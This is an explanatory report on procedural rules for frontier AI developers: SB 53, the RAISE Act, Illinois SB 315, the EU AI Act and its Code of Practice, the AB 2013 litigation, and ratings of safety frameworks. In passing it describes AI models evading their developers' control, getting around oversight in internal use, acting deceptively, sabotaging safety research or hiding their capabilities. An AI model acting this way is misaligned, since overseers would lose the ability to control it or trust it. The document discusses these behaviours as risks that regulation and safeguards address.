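# Procedural rules for frontier AI: transparency, incident reporting, industry coordination and whistleblower protection

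## What are procedural AI rules, and whom do they bind?

Procedural rules for frontier AI are laws and voluntary codes that govern how developers of the most capable AI models deal with risk, without setting how safe a model has to be. They require or invite developers to publish their safety practices, report serious incidents to a public authority, let outsiders check their work and leave employees free to raise concerns. California adopted the first such US state law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. Comparable duties have applied in the European Union since August 2025.

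A substantive rule, by contrast, sets a result that the model must meet. California's legislature has tried both approaches. SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model if its risks were unreasonable or if it could help someone cause critical harm. SB 53, his 2025 bill, requires a large developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis *SB 53* (2025) that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Two developers could therefore set very different danger thresholds and both comply, and no official decides under SB 53 whether a model is too dangerous to release.

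The line between procedural and substantive rules is not always clear. California can fine a developer for departing from its published plan, which makes the plan an enforceable standard, but the developer writes the plan and can limit what it is bound to do by promising little. Illinois forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the filing covers only names, addresses, owners and contact persons, not safety. The EU's upper tier comes closest to a substantive rule because it obliges providers to mitigate systemic risks, but it sets no maximum level of risk for a model.

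The case for procedural rules rests partly on the fact that developers know more about their models than governments do. A developer tests its own model and sees the results first, while a government mostly learns what the developer chooses to release. The expert report that preceded SB 53, which the committee quotes at length, draws a comparison with the tobacco companies that concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and says that frontier laboratories have "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Governments also have to decide when to act. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A disclosure duty commits the state to relatively little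 while producing some of the evidence that a firmer rule would need.

Much of the practice existed before it was required. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and nearly all of this was voluntary. California's legislators found developers' reporting too uneven to rely on and made it compulsory.

### The main instruments

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom approved it. It took effect on January 1, 2026, under the state's default rule for bills that set no starting date. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that sets out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents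 to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They also must not silence or punish employees who work on catastrophic risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, but in an accompanying memorandum she criticized the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced much of the bill with text from California's law, but kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and gave rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version leaves out the third-party audits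 and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act closely follows the California text and adds an annual independent audit. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

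Lawyers disagree about how far the three states' laws have converged. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) had called New York's law another unique state standard. The statutes partly support both readings, since their definitions and the required contents of a framework match almost word for word, but their rules on reporting deadlines, filings and audits differ.

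Article 53 of the EU's 2024 AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, to document the model and adopt a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and finds that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

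Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents it in three chapters: transparency and copyright for all providers, and safety and security for the few whose models carry systemic risk. A signatory gets a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. (At the start of August 2025, Euronews (2025) had put the first group at some 26.)

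xAI, Elon Musk's company, accepted only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, and must show by other adequate means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused altogether. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, told the public in a statement covered by Euronews (2025) that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Refusal does not release a company from the Act: under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that stays outside the Code has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

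### Which companies, and which risks

In the three states, whether the law covers a company depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. A foundation model, meaning a broadly trained model that can adapt to many tasks, counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California and New York cover only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, that much compute. On a plain reading, their laws therefore don't cover a firm that lightly adapts someone else's frontier model.

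How much a covered company has to do then depends on its revenue. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a laboratory with $200 million in sales is large if its parent company has $400 million. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions but sells almost nothing is not large. New York's original act instead combined the compute test with a training cost above $100 million, as MultiState notes, before the amendments adopted California's tests.

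The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. The regulator can also consider a model's parameter count, dataset size, training cost, benchmark performance or number of registered users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models below the threshold. Schwab and colleagues place France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below 10^26, based on outside estimates of their compute. If those estimates are right, neither company is a frontier developer under the American definition, although both have signed the European Code.

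Compute is a convenient test because a company can usually work out before training whether it will exceed the threshold. It is a less convincing measure of danger because a given capability takes fewer operations to reach as training becomes more efficient. The California committee acknowledged that compute may not remain the best proxy. SB 53 therefore directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, with the first due by January 1, 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them.

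Most of the heavier state duties concern a single category of harm. *Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on, storage of or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from one incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

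- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The definition also requires a "single incident", so if a model helped thousands of fraudsters steal modest sums, the losses could exceed $1 billion and still fall outside it unless the thefts formed one incident.

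The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that carried the RAISE amendments, both repeat this definition. Wiley Rein's summary of the final New York law differs in one respect, because it counts evasion of control only where it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The bill places that condition in the definition of a reportable incident. Schwab and colleagues point out that EU law has no direct counterpart to the state category.

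### Two developers compared

Suppose two companies each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and last year one had $200 million in revenue and the other $5 billion.

In California the smaller company must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, covering basics such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must inform the employees responsible for managing that risk of their rights, and it may not retaliate against them. It does not need a frontier AI framework. SB 53's civil penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the act contains no fine for a smaller company that never publishes its report. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue under the act's separate labor provisions.

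The company with $5 billion in annual revenue must do all of this and much more. It must write, publish and follow a framework and review it every year. Its transparency reports must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send Cal OES regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. It must also give relevant employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.02 percent of the company's annual revenue.

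On January 1, 2027, both companies become subject to transparency and incident-reporting duties in New York and Illinois. The larger one must also file disclosure statements there identifying its owners and help pay for oversight. In both states, the maximum penalty for a large developer rises to $3 million after a first violation. The Illinois framework and audit duties apply only to the larger company, starting in January 2028.

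The EU would treat the two developers the same way. Both models exceed the 10^25 threshold by a factor of twenty, so both are presumed to pose systemic risk if the companies offer them on the EU market. The $200 million developer would then have the heavier set of duties in the EU, although it has the lighter set in California.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is narrow because its predecessor, SB 1047, failed. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models, created a state Board of Frontier Models and required third-party audits. It would also have required safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut the whole system down. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

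Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee reproduces, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence, and commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

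The group's report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025. It advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk these models add to what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. It recommended transparency about risks and mitigations, a reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and thresholds that governments could revise or replace as the technology changed. Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations.

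Lawmakers narrowed the bill again in the legislature to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Illinois has since adopted the audits that California dropped. Newsom's complaint about size applies to SB 53 nearly as well as to SB 1047, since both select models by compute. But a mistaken threshold matters less under SB 53, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it faces paperwork rather than a ban on release.

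### Status of the instruments

Based on the effective dates as of September 2026, only California's law and the EU's duties bind developers in early December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect less than a month later.

| Instrument | What it covers | Binding or voluntary | Date of effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Binding | January 1, 2026 | In force |
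| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Binding | January 1, 2027 | Enacted, not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds; adds an annual audit for large developers | Binding | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Enacted, not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | All providers of such models; further duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Binding | August 2, 2025 | In force |
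| EU Code of Practice | Providers that choose to sign; the safety chapter concerns models with systemic risk | Voluntary | Published July 10, 2025 | In use; 21 full signatories at the September 2026 count, xAI for one chapter, Meta outside |

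## What must developers publish about their models and safety practices?

SB 53 requires larger developers to publish a frontier AI framework covering all their frontier models and a transparency report for each new model, and to send Cal OES confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Smaller developers only have to publish the transparency reports.

### The frontier AI framework

The California Legislature listed ten matters in SB 53, and a framework has to describe how the developer approaches each of them:

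- building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
- defining the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
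- using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
- updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to owe the public a new transparency report;
- securing the weights of unreleased models, meaning the numerical parameters that training adjusts, against theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing itself internally so that staff carry out these processes;
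- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer must describe its approach to each matter, but the act largely lets it choose that approach. For example, the item on third parties does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, and a developer that uses none could apparently comply by stating that. However, a developer is legally bound by the promises it does make. If it promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons and then skips the test once, it has broken the law even if the model is harmless. Skipping the same test would not be a violation for a competitor that never promised it.

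Three of the ten matters concern models that the public cannot yet use: the review before extensive internal use, the security of unreleased weights, and the management of risk from internal use. A developer can use a new model internally for weeks or months before release, for instance to write code, and a model that evades its controls could do damage during that time. A rule that applied only at release would not cover this period.

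The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review may end with no change. After making a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 does not define a material change, require anyone to approve one, or forbid a developer to weaken its commitments. On a plain reading, a developer could relax a danger threshold, release a model under the relaxed version and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change. The duty to justify changes still constrains developers somewhat, because outsiders can compare the old and new texts and judge the explanation.

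### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that gives outside testers access to an unreleased model therefore does not have to publish a report yet.

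A smaller developer's report has seven items: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, supported languages, output types such as text or images, intended uses, and general restrictions on use. None of these concerns safety testing. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model. The act sets no minimum level of detail for these summaries, so the developer largely decides how informative its report is.

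Developers may include the report in a system card or model card, the technical descriptions that many laboratories already publish with a new model.

The act is less clear about when an update to an existing model requires a new report. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, so in effect it sets its own test. Smaller developers have no framework, and the act gives them no definition to apply.

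The confidential summaries to Cal OES cover the catastrophic risks of internal use. Large developers must submit them every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify in writing. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders can therefore read in a company's framework how it says it manages these risks, but not what its assessments found.

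### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act does not require a developer to get an official's approval before redacting or to file the unredacted text with Cal OES.

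The ban on false statements partly makes up for this. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not misstate how it implements or complies with its framework. On a plain reading, the ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the published documents. The only exception is for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still break the law.

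### What New York and Illinois change

New York's amended RAISE Act copies nearly all of this. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it has the same framework topics, annual review, 30-day rule, two levels of transparency report, grounds for redaction and ban on false statements. One small difference is that California lets developers set a different reasonable schedule for their summaries of internal-use risk, while New York requires DFS to agree to the change.

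The main addition is a disclosure statement. A large frontier developer must file one with DFS before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, in whole or in part. The statement identifies:

- the names under which the company does business;
- its principal address and its New York office addresses;
- certain beneficial owners, meaning the people or entities that ultimately own the company, with different rules for private and publicly traded firms;
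- contact persons for government inquiries.

The developer renews the statement every two years, and sooner if its ownership changes or the information changes materially. DFS will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contact details. A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Each large developer also pays a pro rata share of the new DFS office's operating costs. The amount will depend on the office's budget and on the number of large frontier developers, which is small.

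DFS will use the statement for administrative purposes, to keep track of which companies it supervises, who owns them and whom to call. California has no equivalent register, so Cal OES has to learn from developers' submissions which companies the law covers. New York's office can also write rules to implement the act, a power that Cal OES generally lacks. DFS could use that power to specify more precisely what a framework or report must contain, without new legislation.

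Illinois' SB 315 follows the California text on what a framework and a transparency report must contain. Like New York's law, it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. Its framework duty starts in January 2028, a year after the rest of the act, but the delay will make little practical difference to a large developer that already has to publish a framework for California. SB 315 also differs from the California and New York laws in requiring a yearly independent audit.

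### The European design

Under the EU's AI Act, developers give most of the detail to the regulator and to firms that build on their models, and publish a smaller part. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers. An annex to the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training method and main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power and energy used. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the provider's evaluations and their results, and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. SB 53 does not require a developer to disclose its parameter count, training compute or energy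 use to anyone.

Developers must also give a separate set of documents to downstream providers, the firms that integrate the model into their own products. A company that builds recruitment software on another firm's model has legal duties under the Act, and it cannot meet them without knowing what the model can do and where it fails. The American state laws do not require separate documentation for downstream firms, so a firm in California gets only the information that developers publish for everyone. The Act exempts free and open-source models from both sets of documentation unless they carry systemic risk.

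Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate the risks, but it doesn't mention a framework or a model report. Those documents come from the Code of Practice, and companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to writing both. Their framework resembles California's, but the AI Office receives it with no redactions except those required by national security law. The model report is due when the provider places a model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. It describes the model, documents how the provider identified, analyzed and mitigated the systemic risks, and explains why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable.

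California's transparency report is also due at release, but SB 53 requires only summaries, not an argument that the model is safe enough. The AI Office learns much more about a signatory's model than Cal OES does. The European public has a weaker right to information than the Californian public, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. In practice, Europeans can read what the same companies post on their websites to comply with SB 53.

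European rules require every provider, including providers of open-source models, to make one document public, a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights. In the Commission's template, issued in July 2025, providers give general information about the model and its training data, list their data sources, and explain how they processed the data. For material scraped from the web, they name the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content taken, and smaller companies name fewer. Providers don't have to list individual works, but a publisher can at least look for its own domain.

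| Regime | Public | Regulator | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework (large developers); transparency report (all frontier developers) | Cal OES: summaries of internal-use risk (large developers) | Public documents only |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same two documents; list of large developers that have filed | DFS: summaries of internal-use risk; disclosure statement | Public documents only |
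| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Transparency report; framework from January 2028 | Disclosure statement | Public documents only |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training content; summaries of safety documents where necessary | AI Office: technical documentation on request; full framework and model report from signatories of the safety chapter | Documentation on capabilities, limits and integration |
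| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Nothing further | Public documents only |

### Training data under AB 2013

California has a separate rule on training data, AB 2013, which is a year older than SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system available to Californians, even for free, if the system or the update came out on or after January 1, 2022. The law has no size threshold and no general exemption for models whose weights anyone can download (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), so it covers many companies that have never trained a frontier model. It exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or for flying aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal bodies.

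The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that addresses twelve topics. Several concern the data's origin, including the sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when it collected and first used them. Others concern the datasets' contents, such as the types and approximate number of data points, and whether the datasets include copyrighted or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. The developer must also explain how the data serve the system's purpose, whether and why it cleaned or altered them, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data. The law contains no penalty of its own, so it would probably be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law.

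AB 2013 does not define how detailed a high-level summary has to be, and the first disclosures were general. OpenAI grouped the data for all its systems into broad classes, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and said collection began around 2018. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, also named only broad groups. An illustrator cannot tell from xAI's disclosure whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing, and the law does not expressly require developers to list individual works.

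### xAI's arguments against the law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court on December 29, 2025. Its complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January the company asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

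The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) starts from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. xAI regards the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, as trade secrets because rivals would pay to know them and the company works to keep them hidden. The core of a trade secret is the owner's right to exclude others from it. xAI argues that publication would permanently end that right, so California would be taking the property outright without paying for it.

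If the court does not find an outright taking, xAI argues that the law is still a taking under the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978). Under that test, a regulation can be a taking depending on how much it costs the owner, how far it upsets the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI says it began investing in its datasets in early 2023, before California legislators introduced the bill. It adds that disclosure would mainly benefit competitors, since ordinary users judge a model by its performance and can do little with facts about datasets.

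The argument from expectations does not apply equally to all of xAI's products. According to the dates in xAI's own motion, Grok-1 and Grok-2 came out before Newsom signed AB 2013, but Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in February and July 2025, when the company knew that a disclosure duty was coming.

xAI's other main argument is that the law compels it to speak. The First Amendment protects a choice not to speak as well as a choice to speak, and the Supreme Court has applied this to statements of fact. xAI relies especially on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a law that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies. The court applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly fitted to it. Few laws survive that test. xAI also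 says that AB 2013 favors some viewpoints over others, since it exempts models for security and aviation and its supporters hoped that it would expose bias.

Third, xAI claims that the law is too vague. AB 2013 does not define "dataset", and it refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which could include much more material. xAI complains that a developer cannot tell whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long.

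### The state's reply and the rulings so far

California answered that the law does not require developers to disclose trade secrets. According to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026), Bonta's opposition described the required information as purely factual and commercial, which would subject the law to a less strict First Amendment test. On appeal, the state added that the summaries help people compare systems and see where biases or limitations might come from, and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

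California's position is stronger because OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing, as Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. If the attorney general accepts those general summaries, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would deprive it of anything valuable. xAI had also published a limited disclosure, which it says reveals no secrets. Its claimed injury therefore depends on California demanding more detail later, and when Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement. He accepts that the takings claim could be stronger because the law applies retroactively to models from 2022, rather than only to models developed after companies knew of the duty, but he concludes that xAI's claims face significant hurdles.

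Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the state to satisfy than strict scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticized the company for relying on generalities and hypothetical cases about the industry. The decision does not settle whether the law is constitutional. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the judge held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief.

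xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his own court in the meantime. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had questions for the state too: Judge Danielle Forrest asked its lawyer where the power to demand information ends. As of November 28 the court had not published a decision, Popular AI reports, and developers still have to post their summaries.

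The climate decision came nine days before the hearing and went partly against California. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated those figures as commercial speech and found the requirement no broader than necessary. But it held that requiring companies to report emissions from elsewhere in their supply chains, or to publish assessments of their climate-related financial risk, probably violates the First Amendment.

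AB 2013 looks closer to the part that survived, because a developer reports facts about data it used. SB 53 may be more vulnerable to challenge, because a frontier AI framework and the risk summaries in a transparency report consist largely of a company's own judgments about what might go wrong, more like the climate risk assessments that the court blocked. However, a state's interest is different and arguably stronger when the risk is catastrophic harm to the public rather than financial risk to a company.

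Sokhansanj expects the compelled-speech theory, if courts accept it, to threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act as well as many financial, environmental and health disclosures. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are better protected than AB 2013 against the trade-secret claim because they let developers redact trade secrets, which AB 2013 does not. But redaction does not resolve the compelled-speech objection. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports California on that point. Its brief, described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should review laws more leniently when those laws give the public accurate information about commercial products.

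## How informative are the published documents, and do developers follow them?

California holds large developers to whatever they promise in their frontier AI frameworks, so the law can achieve little if the promises are few or vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies on how much they had promised. The median company earned 18 percent of the available marks.

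### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The study covers the twelve that did: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others, including Mistral AI, had not published one.

Stelling and colleagues adapted 65 criteria from the way industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance manage risk. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process inside the company. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. A bare mention earns 10 percent, and a structured approach with important gaps earns 50. A company does well on one criterion, for example, only if it states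 the most harm it will accept in each area of risk, such as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers produced the first scores, and two others checked all 780 for consistency.

Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent. The criteria are deliberately demanding, since they compare a young industry with industries that have managed danger for decades. A more useful figure may be the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best existing answer to every criterion. That score is 54 percent, three times the median, so a typical developer could promise far more using only commitments that other developers have already made.

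The gap between the median score and the score from combining the best answers is widest in governance, at 20 percent versus 75. Companies could copy risk committees and internal auditors from banks or from each other, but mostly haven't. The best answers combined score only 39 percent in risk analysis, which suggests that the industry doesn't yet know how to do this well.

Some gaps appear in nearly every framework. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of danger they had not already listed, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they accept, because they use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a test for what qualifies. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent, since companies mostly describe research they hope will help. Seven companies scored zero on internal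 audit. None promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

Vague wording makes SB 53 harder to enforce. A prosecutor trying to prove that a company had exceeded an "acceptable" level of risk would first have to establish what the company meant by "acceptable".

The scores cover only what companies have written, so a careful company with a thin document scores badly, while one that promises a lot scores well even if it breaks its promises. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The method also gives credit for having a danger threshold, even one set too high to catch anything. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent, but the researchers published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check that one.

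### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. No company got more than a C+ overall. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent every company a survey, which five returned. Reviewers graded the areas they knew against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

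| Company | Stelling and colleagues: framework score | Future of Life Institute: grade for safety framework | Future of Life Institute: overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two rankings of frameworks nearly match, but they are not independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that part of the index, although its own reviewers decided the grades. The rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because Meta sets out concrete threat scenarios and Google DeepMind hedges more of its commitments. By July 2026 all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks, so the institute's reviewers were also judging newer material.

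The reviewers complained that companies rarely express their thresholds as numbers, so outsiders have to guess what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also found it hard to tell who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI has thresholds but no procedure that links crossing one to a release decision.

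The institute takes companies' official reports as true, since it cannot verify them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This could lower every grade, but it explains less well why one company outranks another.

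Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes developers of open-weight models, whose customers add their own safety controls. Mistral's F for its safety framework also warrants caution, because the company has published no framework but, as a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, may have sent one only to the AI Office.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group The Midas Project made the first public allegation that a company had violated the law by breaking its own framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework promises special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to keep them from acting deceptively, sabotaging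 safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute over what triggers the promise. The Midas Project argues that a high cyber rating is enough to trigger it. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over extended periods. It used those words in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI said that the framework's own wording was "ambiguous" and that the report clarified what the company had intended.

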